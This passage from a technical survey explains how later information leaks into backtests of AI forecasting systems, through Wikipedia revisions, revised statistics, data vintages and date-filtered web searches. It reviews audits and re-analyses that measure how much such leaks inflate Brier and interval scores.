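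The extension could not restore old styles and scripts without changes to MediaWiki. In one example, the current style sheet put a picture of a shield over the text of an old revision. Such display errors rarely matter to a forecaster that reads only the text. A greater limitation is that a site's administrators have to install the extension, so a researcher can use it on a private copy of Wikipedia but can't add it to the public one.

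### Deleted, hidden, renamed and merged articles

When administrators delete an article, its history disappears from public view. The revisions remain in the database, where administrators can still retrieve them, according to Liquipedia's *Page History*, a help page from a wiki about computer-game competitions. Mitrevski and colleagues describe the loss as permanent, which it is for most researchers. But a full copy of Wikipedia's history made soon after the forecast date would still contain articles that administrators deleted later.

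Deleted articles can bias a backtest even when the surviving ones are unchanged. Suppose that five candidates in an election each had an article on the forecast date, and administrators later deleted the articles on two of the losers as too obscure. A forecaster that searches the surviving articles finds three candidates and may infer that the other two had no chance. Mitrevski and colleagues call wrong links due to deleted articles exceedingly rare, so the effect on a typical question is probably small. It may be larger for minor candidates, rumoured products and other subjects whose importance depends on later events.

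Administrators can also hide individual revisions, for example because they contain defamatory text. If the revision that was current on the forecast date is hidden, the researcher has to use the last visible one before it. This may omit some facts known by the forecast date, but it doesn't introduce later ones.

When a Wikipedia article is renamed, its full history moves to the new title, and the old title becomes a redirect to it. A request under the old title may therefore find only the redirect's history, which begins with the renaming. If the forecast date is earlier, the response is empty, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that Wikipedia had no article on the subject. Editors may also have since reused the old title for another subject. Requesting an article by its page number is safer because that number stays the same when the title changes.

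Some editors rename an article by copying its text into a new page. The earlier revisions stay with the old page, so the new page seems to begin on the day of the copying. A merger has a similar effect, since one of the two articles usually becomes a redirect but keeps its own history, which is still available under the old title. Administrators can join histories that copying has split. If both pages existed at the same time, the joined list may contain revisions from both for that period, and the last one before the forecast date can belong to the wrong page.

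### Vandalism at the chosen minute

The last revision before the forecast date may be one that a vandal has just damaged. Suppose the forecast is set at noon. An editor adds news to the article at 11.40, someone replaces the whole text with an insult at 11.58, and another editor restores the 11.40 version at 12.03. A request for the last revision before noon returns the insult. A visitor at noon would have seen the same page, but a human forecaster would have reloaded it a few minutes later or looked at the history.

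MediaWiki adds a "Reverted" tag to edits that someone later undid. In the example, skipping every revision with this tag gives the text of 11.40, which is the best result, but the tag depends on an edit made after the forecast date. If the edit of 11.58 had reported a minister's resignation, and another editor had removed it at 12.03 because the ministry had denied the story, skipping the edit would give the forecaster information from a denial that nobody had yet read.

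A rule that uses only earlier information is to take the revision that was current for the longest part of the preceding 24 hours. If $s_i$ is the time at which an editor saved revision $i$, its share of that day is

$$\ell_i = \min(s_{i+1},\, t) - \max(s_i,\, t - 24\text{ h}).$$

For the latest revision before $t$, the rule uses $t$ in place of the time of the next edit, so nothing after the forecast date affects the choice. In the example, the two-day-old text counts as live for 23 hours and 40 minutes, the text with the news for 18 minutes, and the insult for two minutes. The rule therefore picks the two-day-old text, which lacks the news. On a quiet article, the rule usually picks the same revision as the plain request. On a busy one, it can miss up to a day of updates, which matters less if the forecaster also has news stories from that day.

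### The delay between an event and its entry

Wikipedia's editors rely on published sources, so a fact normally appears in an article some time after it becomes public. The delay may be only minutes for an article that many people watch, but years for a neglected one. The revision from the forecast date therefore omits some facts that were already public. This is the opposite of a leak, and it can make a forecaster look less accurate than it would have been with access to that day's news.

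A researcher can use an article's revision history to measure how long the article took to reflect a particular event, such as Finland's accession to NATO. They can request the revisions from the day of the accession onwards with `rvdir=newer`, find the first one that counts Finland as a member, and compare its time with that of the first public report. The result holds only for that article, because different people may maintain the article on NATO, the one on Finland and a list of military alliances. The researcher also has to check the templates separately, since an editor may have updated the list of members in a template before anyone changed the text.

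An editor who expects an event may also write that it has happened before it does, and a false report can stay in an article until someone checks it. A backtest should keep these errors, just as it should keep the original error in a news story.

### What a title gives away

The title of a Wikipedia article can reveal the answer to a forecasting question, even if the forecaster never reads the article. Suppose a question from March asks whether a prime minister will resign before July. If a search of today's Wikipedia returns an article titled "Resignation of" followed by her name, the forecaster knows the outcome. A program that requests the article's text as of March will get nothing, because the article did not exist then, but the title will still appear in the search results. The program therefore has to remove articles that did not yet exist before it shows the results to the forecaster.

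Links in an old revision can also leak later facts. Wikipedia shows links to existing articles in blue and links to missing articles in red. If an editor adds a red link in January for a planned summit and someone creates the article in May, anyone who opens the January revision today sees a blue link, which suggests that the summit took place. To prevent this, Mitrevski and colleagues showed all links in red and published a table of every page's creation time. If the linked article was created after the forecast date, the link was red on that date. This check fails for articles that administrators have since deleted, because they are missing from the table.

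An article's new title can disclose an outcome even when the text comes from an old revision. Editors might call an article "Next Ruritanian general election" until the government sets a date, then rename it "2027 Ruritanian general election". The API then returns revisions from before the announcement under the new title. If the forecasting question is whether the election will take place in 2027, that title gives the answer, even though the text of the revision is unchanged. A redirect can have the same effect if editors point the name of an office to the person who won it. WikiHist.html includes a history of redirects so that researchers can find out where each one led at a given time.

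### How forecasting benchmarks use old revisions

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes FABench, a benchmark of 287 questions with a forecast date of 1 July 2026. Its forecasters can search 684 Wikipedia revisions and a large news archive. When the questions were written, the researchers listed Wikipedia articles on the people, organisations and topics named in the questions and their sources. They then took the last revision of each article before the forecast date. Wikipedia is meant to provide background, while the news archive covers recent developments, which Wikipedia is slower to record.

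Choosing Wikipedia articles from a question's sources is safe only if the sources are old enough. For questions on geopolitics, sports, culture, health and weather, some of the models that wrote FABench's questions searched the open web, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some questions were written with the outcome visible. A source from August may name a person who mattered to the question only after 1 July. That person's Wikipedia article would then be in the collection because of later events, even though its text is from June. This hint is probably weak, because the forecaster never sees the list of articles and must find them among about 20 million news documents.

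FABench also lets its forecasters search the live web. If the search returns a Wikipedia article, the system replaces it with the last revision before the forecast date. A language model checks other pages for later information, but Wang and colleagues don't apply this check to the Wikipedia revisions. Skipping it is reasonable for stored wikitext. If a system requests the rendered page from MediaWiki, however, the page will include today's templates, and the check would be worth running. The address in a search result can also reveal later information, since it normally contains the article's current title.

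Wang and colleagues tested the models with and without the archive, but they did not test the Wikipedia revisions separately from the news. Their scores therefore can't show how much the revisions helped.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, uses old revisions for a narrower purpose. His system answers questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that takes some of its questions from Wikipedia tables. One such question is whether the chess player Alexandra Kosteniuk's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, will be at least 1% higher on a later date than on the forecast date. For a player rated 2,500, that means a gain of at least 25 points. Murphy's forecaster can fetch the page with the ratings, or one section of it, as it stood at or before the forecast date.

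The answer to this question depends on the rating that Wikipedia shows, so Wikipedia's delay in updating matters. If the table still had last month's rating on the forecast date, that rating is the right starting value, even if the chess federation had already published a new one. In that case, the revision that was live on that date is better evidence than the federation's own list.

The tool can't improve the scores on such questions by much. Murphy found that about 1% of the questions on a 1% rise in rating resolve "yes", so someone who always answers 1% can expect a Brier score of about 0.01, which is already close to the perfect score of 0. Of the questions on players' ranks, 68% resolve "yes", and always answering 68% gives an expected score of about 0.22, so the old table may help more there.

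Murphy provides the Wikipedia tool only for questions that come from Wikipedia. On most others, the forecaster has a general search and a tool that opens a given address. He notes that the second tool can't filter by date, and he blocks sites that might contain the outcome. Unless the blocked sites include Wikipedia, a forecaster with a question from a prediction market could open the current version of the article on the question's subject. It would be safer to send every request for a Wikipedia address to the tool for old revisions.

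### A procedure for using Wikipedia in a backtest

1. Set the forecast date as an exact time in UTC. If only the day is known, use its first moment.
2. Choose the articles from the question and from sources that were public by then. Do not choose them from today's search results or from links in today's articles.
3. Find the page number of each article. Check the record of renamings for the title it had on the forecast date, and look for older text under redirects, merged articles and copied pages.
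4. Request one revision with the forecast date as the start time and the direction set to "older". Check the time stamp that comes back. If there is no revision, leave the article out. If its text is hidden, go back to the last visible revision.
5. Decide in advance how to treat vandalism, and apply a rule that does not depend on later edits. Keep a note of every article for which the rule picks something other than the last revision.
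6. For a forecaster that reads only text, use the stored wikitext and remove the calls to templates. If the templates contain facts that the question needs, build the page in a private copy of MediaWiki, with the last version of each template and module before the forecast date.
7. In pages built this way, replace values from Wikidata with those in its own history, and set the clock to the forecast date so that ages and similar results come out right. Remove the images or take the old files from their histories.
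8. Give the forecaster the article under its old title. Remove the current address and any sign of whether a linked article exists today.
9. Save the finished text with the revision numbers of the article and its templates, because administrators may later delete or hide them.
10. Add news stories saved before the forecast date, especially from the last few days, to make up for Wikipedia's delay.

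## Running data pages and revised statistics

Wikipedia is unusual in letting anyone read its old versions. Publishers of missile trackers, price tables and health dashboards also keep revising their pages to keep them current, but many show only the latest version.

El Lahib and colleagues found such a page in the search results for their question about another North Korean missile launch before 2024. The forecast date was 11 November 2021, and the filtered search returned a missile database that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, first published in 2017. The publication date was correct, but CSIS had kept adding launches, and by the time of the search the list ran through 2023. A human reader could see from "1984-present" in the page's address that the list is still growing, but a date filter doesn't use that information.

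A researcher could delete every launch after 11 November 2021, but this has the same weaknesses as cutting a live blog by its time stamps. Each row gives the date of the launch, not the date someone entered or last edited the row. If analysts decided in 2022 that a test from September 2021 had used a different missile, the corrected row would remain. Totals and charts may also still include the deleted launches.

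Trackers can leak a "no" as well as a "yes". If a thorough list runs to the end of 2023 and contains no launch after the forecast date, the forecaster can conclude there was none. The CNN timeline that El Lahib and colleagues found for their question on a war between the United States and Iran leaked a "no" because it mentioned no such war. Software that only looks for statements about later events could easily miss such a leak.

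### Price tables

A table of historical prices changes every trading day. Chai and colleagues describe Yahoo Finance's page for Apple shares, which has a stable address and an old indexing date, but its table extends to whatever day the reader requests. No single date applies to the whole page, because each row became public on a different day.

A forecasting agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered questions about two prices on 23 January 2026. It answered each question three times with unrestricted web access and three times with a filter that blocked later information.

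| Price on 23 January 2026 | True value | Answers without the filter | Answers with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close of the Nikkei 225, a Japanese share index | 53,846.87 | 53,846.87 in all three runs | 54,110.50; 53,796.27; 54,172.09 |
| Day's high for Apple shares | $249.41 | $249.41 in all three runs | $250.90; $250.92; $252.40 |

In the unfiltered Nikkei run that Chai and colleagues trace, the agent's first search returned the Yahoo Finance price page as its top result. The text snippet under that result already included the row for 23 January, so the agent copied the figure without opening the page.

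The filtered answers look like real forecasts, whereas without the filter the same agent would have seemed able to predict share prices to the cent. The filtered answers for the Nikkei missed by between 0.1% and 0.6%. The answer of 54,110.50 came from an undated LinkedIn post that quoted the index's close on another day. In one of the Apple runs, the agent found the previous day's high of $251.00 and answered $250.92. That missed by $1.51, which is hardly better than the $1.59 it would have missed by if it had repeated the last known price.

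Price tables are easier to repair than most running pages, because a researcher can remove every row after the forecast date. If the forecast is made during the trading day, the researcher must also remove that day's row, since nobody knows the high or the closing price until the market closes.

Even so, the remaining rows may not show what a reader saw at the time. Suppose a share trades at $400 in March and the company splits each share into four in June. Many sites then divide all earlier prices by four, so the row for March now shows $100. A forecaster that sees this row and is asked, as of March, whether the share will close above $350 in May would think this almost impossible, so the later change makes the forecaster look worse than it is. If it also reads a March news story that mentions a price of $400, it may work out that a split is coming.

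### When old figures change

The share split is a simple case of a wider problem, in which the publisher revises a figure for a period that ended before the forecast date. Suppose that on the forecast date a health agency's table shows 100 hospital admissions for one week and 80 for the next, because some hospitals have not yet sent in their numbers for the second week. A month later the agency raises the second figure to 120. Admissions seemed to be falling on the forecast date, but anyone who opens the table today sees that they were rising.

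Let $y_m(s)$ be the figure for period $m$ as published at time $s$. A researcher who downloads the table at a later time $T$ and deletes the rows after the forecast date $t$ gets

$$\{\,y_m(T) : m \le t\,\},$$

but the forecaster should have

$$\{\,y_m(t) : m \le t\,\},$$

without any periods for which the publisher had not yet released a figure. In the example, the researcher's table gives 120 for the second week, and the right one gives 80. The difference is easy to overlook because every row has an early date and no row mentions a later event.

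Some calculations bring later data into early rows even if nobody corrects anything. Many dashboards smooth daily counts with a seven-day average. If the average is centred on the day in question, it equals

$$\bar{x}_d = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k=-3}^{3} x_{d+k},$$

where $x_d$ is the count on day $d$. The row for the forecast date then includes the counts of the next three days. Seasonal adjustment, which removes regular yearly patterns from economic series, can have a similar effect over a much longer span, because statisticians re-estimate the patterns as new years of data come in.

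### COVID-19 forecasts with revised data

A prominent claim about AI forecasting shows how much such revisions can matter. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) presented Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a system from Google. A language model writes a program for a task, the system scores it, and the model rewrites the most promising versions, thousands of times if necessary. One task was to forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States in the 2024–25 season.

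The benchmark was the COVID-19 Forecast Hub of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Every week, dozens of teams send the Hub forecasts for 52 states and territories, covering the current week and the next three. The Hub combines them into an ensemble forecast, which has usually been hard to beat.

Each forecast consists of 23 quantiles, which give a middle estimate and 11 ranges around it, from narrow to wide. The weighted interval score measures how far the middle estimate was from the true number and adds, for each range, its width and a penalty if the true number fell outside it. Lower scores are better, so a team does best with narrow ranges that still contain the true number. The score has the same unit as the forecast, so a mean score gives most weight to states and weeks with many admissions.

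ERA chose a new forecasting program for each period by testing candidates on the preceding six weeks, which kept later weeks out of the model's training and selection. But Aygün and colleagues used the admissions data as they stood on 1 May 2025 for the whole season, and acknowledged in their methods that this ignored differences from the data available on each forecast date. The teams in the Hub had only the provisional figures when they submitted their forecasts each week.

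On this basis, ERA had a mean score of 25.9 and the CDC ensemble 29.1, an 11% improvement for ERA. Bracher and Funk (2026) argue in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* that nearly all of the improvement came from the revised data. They first noticed that the forecasts of 28 December 2024 accounted for 28% of it. ERA's mean score for that date was 49 against the ensemble's 73, and figures from the holiday season are especially prone to revision. In the published charts for Washington DC and Puerto Rico, the ensemble's forecasts also repeatedly started at a different level from the final data just before them, which suggests that the teams had worked from different numbers.

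Aygün and colleagues shared their forecasts on request, so Bracher and Funk could compare them with the size of each revision. For each of 1,430 cases (one state in one week), they measured how much the latest figure available on the forecast date later changed. In the nine cases with the largest changes, ERA's mean score was 88 and the ensemble's was 189, a total difference of about 909 points. The difference over all 1,430 cases was about 4,576 points, or 3.2 per case, so those nine cases, 0.6% of the total, account for 20% of the reported advantage.

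They then grouped all the cases by the size of the revision and divided ERA's mean score by the ensemble's in each group. A ratio of 1 means the two did equally well, and a lower ratio means ERA did better.

| Later change in the latest figure | Share of cases | Ratio in this group | Ratio in this group and all above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Over 1%, up to 5% | 21% | 0.92 | 0.94 |
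| Over 5%, up to 10% | 20% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Over 10%, up to 25% | 22% | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Over 25% | 18% | 0.69 | 0.89 |

ERA had no advantage where the data barely changed and a 31% advantage where they changed by more than a quarter. Sorting by the change in the number of admissions instead of the percentage change gives similar results, with a ratio of 1.01 where the figure changed by at most one admission and 0.81 where it changed by more than 25.

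The table is strong evidence that revised data inflated the result, but weaker evidence that revisions explain nearly all of it. Without the cases that changed by more than 25%, ERA still leads by 7%. Some of this lead may come from smaller revisions, including revisions to figures from earlier weeks, which the sorting leaves out, and some may be skill. The groups may also differ in other ways, since changes are probably smaller in absolute terms for quiet weeks and small states. Rerunning ERA with the figures that were available each week would directly test how much of the lead came from revisions. Until someone does that, the safest reading is that ERA matched the ensemble where the comparison was fair, a result that Bracher and Funk still call impressive.

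The re-analysis covers the season-long comparison. Aygün and colleagues also reported 14 programs that beat the ensemble over three weeks in April 2025. Those programs also had the data as it stood on 1 May, though fewer revisions to such recent weeks would have arrived by then.

Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in a later test, *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, by forecasting influenza, COVID-19 and RSV, a common respiratory virus, in real time during the 2025–26 season. Their combination of many machine-written models matched or outperformed the CDC ensembles. Bracher and Funk add that it came top of the leader board for all three diseases, and call its performance convincing. They see no conflict with their own findings, because the method had changed considerably and forecasters' rankings can shift a lot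 between seasons. The real-time result is good evidence for the newer system but doesn't show that the 11% for 2024–25 was right.

Bracher and Funk promise to link any reply from the original authors in their manuscript, which so far contains no such link.

### Data vintages and where to find them

A data vintage is a statistical series exactly as it stood on a given day. The best-known archive of economic vintages is ALFRED, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis runs alongside FRED, its database of current figures. For each value, ALFRED records the first and last day on which it was the current one. An invented example for the number of jobs added in January might look like this:

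| Jobs added in January | Current from | Current until |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 4 February | 3 March |
| 120,000 | 4 March | 2 February of the next year |
| 60,000 | 3 February of the next year | Still current |

For a forecast date of 20 February, the right figure is 150,000, and for 20 June it is 120,000. In general, a researcher takes the value whose first day $v$ and last day $u$ satisfy

$$v \le t \le u.$$

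Ahmed (2026), in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*, warns that the forecaster must not see the last day on which a figure holds. Someone who sees on 20 February that the figure of 150,000 holds "until 3 March" learns that a revision is coming. Ahmed has so far run his software only on synthetic data, so his paper offers useful rules for handling vintages but doesn't measure how much they matter for real series.

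A request to the archive has to specify the historical date. In FRED's API, this means setting both `realtime_start` and `realtime_end` to the forecast date. If a program omits them, it gets today's figures for past months instead of the figures available on the forecast date.

The archive's dates don't always show exactly when a value was published, because a date may come from the agency's release or from the data provider, depending on the series. Ahmed treats a value as known only at the end of its first day, and suggests repeating the test with a delay of one business day to see whether the result changes. For a forecast made at nine in the morning on the day of a release, the previous day's vintage is the safe choice.

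Some series entered ALFRED after years of revisions, so the first archived values for their early periods are already revised. A researcher has to check how far back the archive's coverage of each series goes before calling any value a first estimate.

Both figures used to calculate a growth rate should come from the same vintage. Suppose an agency reports 500,000 factory jobs for September and 504,000 for October, a gain of 4,000. It later raises both numbers by 6,000, which leaves the gain unchanged. A researcher who takes October's 504,000 from the first release and September's 506,000 from the later one calculates a loss of 2,000 jobs, which the agency never reported.

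Archives of health data are newer. Bracher and Funk point to an open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators, described by Reinhart and colleagues in 2021, that lets researchers retrieve old snapshots. They also mention EpiBenchmark, a 2026 tool, still at version 0.0.1, that fetches the vintages for a test and freezes them so that others can repeat the scoring. They prefer to test forecasting systems live through the Hubs, where the later data don't yet exist.

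Companies also revise their accounts. Paleka and colleagues, citing a 2015 work by Breitschwerdt, note that the American energy company Enron drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001, and that many data repositories no longer carry the original values. In a backtest set before the change, a forecaster with the restated accounts would see a much weaker company than investors saw, and might correctly predict trouble for a reason nobody outside the company could have known. As with a corrected news story, the researcher has to restore the original figures, even though they were false. Enron is too old a case to test current language models, but any company that restates its accounts today creates the same problem for backtests of the next few years.

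Ahmed points out that a model may also recall a revised figure from its training data even when the table it is given shows the earlier one. Choosing recent periods helps only if the revisions were also made after the model's training ended.

### Which figure settles the question

Revisions can also change the answer researchers score a forecast against. In the hospital example, the agency first reported 80 admissions for the second week and later raised the figure to 120. Suppose the question was whether the first published figure would exceed 100. The right answer is "no", but someone who checks today's table will record a "yes". A forecaster who gave "yes" a probability of 20% then scores 0.64 instead of 0.04, and a worse forecaster who said 80% gets the 0.04.

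Using old vintages as evidence doesn't prevent this error. A backtest has to fix two dates separately. The forecaster's evidence must be what was available on the forecast date, and the outcome must come from the release that the question names. The first estimate isn't always the right outcome. A hospital manager wants to know how many patients will actually arrive, so the later figure of 120 is more useful to her. A trader who bets on the market's reaction to a release cares only about the figure in that release.

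Ahmed defines a separate target for each purpose. If $r$ is the day on which the agency first publishes the figure for period $m$, the targets are

$$F = y_m(r) \qquad\text{and}\qquad M = y_m(r + L),$$

where $L$ is a fixed delay, normally 180 days. The later target $M$ is whatever value is current on that day, even if the agency has not revised it yet or will revise it again. This avoids having to decide which figure is final, since an agency may change its methods and reopen a series many years later.

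A forecaster could sensibly give the two different probabilities. If the agency's first reports usually fall a third short of the later ones, a forecaster who expects 120 patients should expect a first report of about 80, and so should think $F$ is unlikely to exceed 100 but $M$ is likely to. If the question is only whether "admissions will exceed 100", two researchers can defensibly resolve it in opposite ways. The wording needs to specify the publisher, the series and the release, for example "the figure in the agency's first report for that week".

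If a question asks how much a published number will change, such as a chess rating in a Wikipedia table, the starting value should come from the version available on the forecast date. A change of scale can cause even larger errors than a revision. Suppose a question asked whether a price index would exceed 115, and the agency published 121. The agency later changes the index's base year, and the figure for the same month becomes 108. Today's table gives a "no", although the prices measured that month are the same.

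Trackers cause similar trouble when a question's answer depends on them. Suppose a question asks whether a tracker of North Korean missile launches will list an intercontinental missile by the end of the year. In December the tracker lists a launch as medium-range, and in March its editors reclassify the missile as intercontinental. The answer remains "no" if the question refers to the tracker as it stood on 31 December, but becomes "yes" if it refers to what North Korea actually launched, because the March correction is better evidence of that.

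Saving the outcome data along with the questions prevents later changes from altering the scores. Aygün and colleagues did this in another test, on GIFT-Eval, a collection of time series for comparing forecasting methods. They used only the data and leaderboard of 18 May 2025, because the organisers made major corrections to the data and the scoring that July. Their scores can't be compared with those on the current leaderboard, but ERA and its competitors were tested on the same data.

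When no archive has the release that a question names, Ahmed counts the outcome as missing instead of filling it in from the latest download. He does the same for a recent period if the 180 days had not passed when the researcher saved the archive.

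## How often later facts get through, and what they do to scores

The NATO and North Korea examples come from an audit in which El Lahib and colleagues counted how often date-filtered searches return later information. They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus tournaments and used the day each question opened as its forecast date. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries per question, which the researchers ran through Google with the `before:` operator and through DuckDuckGo with a date range. They collected 38,879 pages from Google and 34,454 from DuckDuckGo, which gave usable results for 389 of the questions.

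OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b then read each page along with the question, the forecast date and the true answer, and rated the later information on it from 0 to 4. Its instructions include an invented example, in which the question is whether countries X and Y will ratify a treaty by 2024 and the forecast date is in January 2021:

| Rating | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No later information, or none that matters | A notice reading "Copyright 2024" |
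| 1 | On the topic, but no help with the answer | The treaty's secretariat renamed a working group in 2024 |
| 2 | A weak hint | X joined a related initiative in 2023 |
| 3 | A major signal, or the answer to part of the question | X's parliament introduced a ratification bill in 2023 |
| 4 | Reveals the answer | The official registry lists X as having ratified and states that Y is not eligible |

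A page that leaks a "no" by not mentioning an event can be rated at most 3. Many questions resolve "no" because nothing happened, so this cap probably keeps some pages that reveal the answer out of the top category.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page rated 1 or higher | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Questions with at least one page rated 2 or higher | 94.1% | 96.1% |
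| Questions with at least one page rated 3 or higher | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page rated 4 | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The two search engines returned almost the same share of pages containing later information, but DuckDuckGo's results revealed the answer to many more questions. The share of such pages is therefore a poor guide to how many questions have leaked answers.

Much of the later information is harmless. For 93 of the questions, El Lahib and colleagues report that Google returned an average of 73.5 pages with no later information and 9.6 with at least a weak hint of the answer, including 2.6 that revealed it. With about 99 pages per question, about 16 therefore contained later information that would not have helped a forecaster.

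The rates per question also depend on how many pages a forecaster opens. If 2.6 of 99 pages reveal the answer and a forecaster opens ten at random, it has about a one-in-four chance of opening at least one of them. The real risk may be higher, because a page that reports the outcome is likely to rank well for a query about it.

Older forecast dates had higher rates. The set contained no questions from 2024.

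| Year of the forecast date | Pages with later information, Google | Pages with later information, DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 46.3% | 47.1% |
| 2022 | 46.5% | 48.0% |
| 2023 | 34.5% | 31.4% |
| 2025 | 26.6% | 27.7% |

This fits the idea that pages gain later facts as time passes. More than half of the Google pages are for questions from 2025, which pulls the overall rate down to 33.2%, while the plain average of the four yearly rates is 38.5%. Choosing recent questions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since more than a quarter of the pages for 2025 still contained later information.

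### How reliable the ratings are

Two people rated 134 of the pages by the same rules and settled their disagreements by discussion. The model's rating matched theirs in 76.1% of cases, counting ratings of 0 and 1 as the same. Most mismatches were between neighbouring ratings. The model's F1 score for recognising pages that reveal the answer was 0.82 out of 1. The researchers checked the model's instructions against these pages while writing the instructions, so agreement on new pages may be somewhat lower.

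Rating errors matter more for the question rates than for the page rates, because a single wrong 4 among 99 pages makes a question count as revealed. If the model wrongly gave a 4 to one harmless page in 500, about 18% of the questions with no real leak of the answer would count as revealed. A sample of 134 pages is too small to detect such a low error rate. The model could also err in the other direction by missing later facts on pages longer than about 6,000 words, because it saw only the most relevant excerpts of those pages.

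### What the leaked pages did to the Brier score

To measure the effect on accuracy, El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025. For each of them, Google had returned at least one page that revealed the answer. The model forecast the same questions with different sets of pages:

| Pages shown to the forecaster | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
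|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Only pages without later information | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Only pages rated 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Only pages rated 3 or 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Only pages rated 4 | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

The mean score fell by 55%, from 0.242 with clean pages to 0.108 with strong leaks. The median scores correspond to giving the true outcome a probability of about 68% with clean pages and about 88% with strong leaks. The forecaster did about as well with no pages as with clean ones.

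A forecaster that finds the answer and relies on it should score close to 0. The median is close to 0 but the mean is not, so the forecaster must have been badly wrong on a minority of the questions. Some pages rated 4 may not have revealed the answer. The forecasting instructions also discouraged reliance on the leaked information. They told the model that nothing had yet satisfied the conditions for a "yes", warned that the snippets might be misleading, and recommended extra weight on the status quo. With different instructions, the same pages might have lowered the score further.

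An ordinary backtest would probably show a smaller effect than this experiment did. The researchers chose the 93 questions because their answers had leaked, and they showed the forecaster the leaking pages without the clean ones that would normally surround them. They also used the same model as judge and forecaster, and they acknowledge that it may read a page the same way in both roles, even when that reading is wrong.

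The clean pages also don't fully represent what was knowable at the time. The researchers removed every page with later information, including revised pages whose earlier versions a forecaster could have read then. If those earlier versions contained useful evidence, a forecaster with no later information would have scored better than 0.242, and the leak accounts for only part of the difference.

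### An illustration for a whole backtest

The experiment doesn't show how much leakage would change the average score over a full set of questions, but a simple calculation gives an idea. This is an illustration, not a measurement. Let $f$ be the share of questions on which the forecaster reads a page that reveals the answer. If it scores 0.129 on those and 0.242 on the rest, its average is

$$B = 0.129f + 0.242(1-f).$$

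With $f = 0.41$, the share of questions for which Google returned such a page, the average is about 0.196, which is 19% lower than 0.242. If the forecaster opens the revealing page for only half of those questions, the average is about 0.219.

The first figure is calculated as if the forecaster always finds the revealing page, which exaggerates the effect. But the formula treats all the other questions as clean, although 30% of the 393 questions had a major leak that did not reveal the answer. It also uses scores on 93 questions from 2025 for every year and topic.

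Leaked answers on even a modest share of questions can improve a score by as much as the difference between good models. Tao and colleagues gave four models the same evidence and found Brier scores from 0.217 to 0.244, a range of 0.027. According to the formula, leaked answers on 24% of the questions would improve a score by the same amount.

### Searching again after the questions had settled

Tao and colleagues tested commercial search services for developers, using much more recent questions. They drew 60 settled questions from their collection, 44 of them on sports and culture. They set each question's forecast date to the last time they had saved search results before the event. After the outcome was known, they repeated two of the original queries, once without a date filter and once with the service's own filter.

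A language model that was given the outcome flagged every search result containing information from after the forecast date. It also flagged every question for which the leaking results almost stated the outcome. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash then forecast the outcome of each question from the filtered results and, for comparison, from the results Tavily had returned for the same queries before the event.

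| Search service | Brier score, filtered | Questions revealed, filtered | Questions revealed, unfiltered | Leaking results, filtered | Leaking results, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exa | 0.080 | 92% | 90% | 27% | 31% |
| Tavily | 0.137 | 60% | 87% | 18% | 42% |
| Serper | 0.194 | 43% | 73% | 17% | 32% |
| Parallel | Not tested | No suitable filter | 90% | No suitable filter | 37% |

The results saved before the event are the baseline. The judge marked 3% of them as leaking and 10% of the questions as revealed, and Gemini scored 0.224. These rates are above zero partly because some outcomes were already clear on the forecast date, for example when a review score had already passed the threshold in the question. In other cases the judge was wrong, for example when it mistook an article about an earlier game for a report of the one in question. The rates for filtered results probably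 include similar cases, so a few percentage points of each are not real leakage.

Each filter failed differently. Exa's removed every result that Exa dated after the forecast date, but 61% of the results it returned had no date. The share of revealed questions barely changed, by about one question. Even with the filter on, 12% of results from Serper, which sells access to Google's results, were dated after the forecast date. Tavily gives no dates, so outsiders can't check what its filter does.

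The other services also leave many results undated. In the last round of searches for each question, 39% of Exa's results had a date, compared with 55% of Serper's and 56% of Parallel's. Roughly 2,500 documents in the collection have the impossible dates described earlier.

Gemini's score of 0.080 with Exa's filtered results would make it look like an extraordinary forecaster. Market prices at the last collection before each event scored 0.176 over all 144 settled questions. Gemini's scores with Exa's and Tavily's filtered results were significantly better than the baseline of 0.224, but its score of 0.194 with Serper's was not. However, the baseline uses Tavily's results, and Serper's are less useful to begin with. With results returned before the events, Gemini scored 0.255 using Serper and 0.218 using Tavily over the 144 questions. A comparison with Serper's own earlier results might therefore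 show a larger effect of leakage.

Serper's results revealed the answers to 43% of the questions, close to the 41% that El Lahib and colleagues found for Google, but the similarity is misleading. Tao and colleagues had only 12 to 16 filtered results per question, about a seventh as many as El Lahib and colleagues. Most of Tao's questions concerned sports or culture, and many sites publish a match result within minutes. The forecast dates were also shortly before the events, so a query for the latest news easily finds a report of the outcome. The share of answers revealed depends on the questions and queries as well as the filter.

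### Why other audits find lower rates

Other researchers report much less leakage. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system that searches the web, estimates from a manual check of 502 search records that about 1.65% of all search results reveal something from after the forecast date. At that rate, if leaks occurred independently, a forecaster that saw 50 results would have a 56% chance of seeing at least one leak, though not every leak would reveal the answer.

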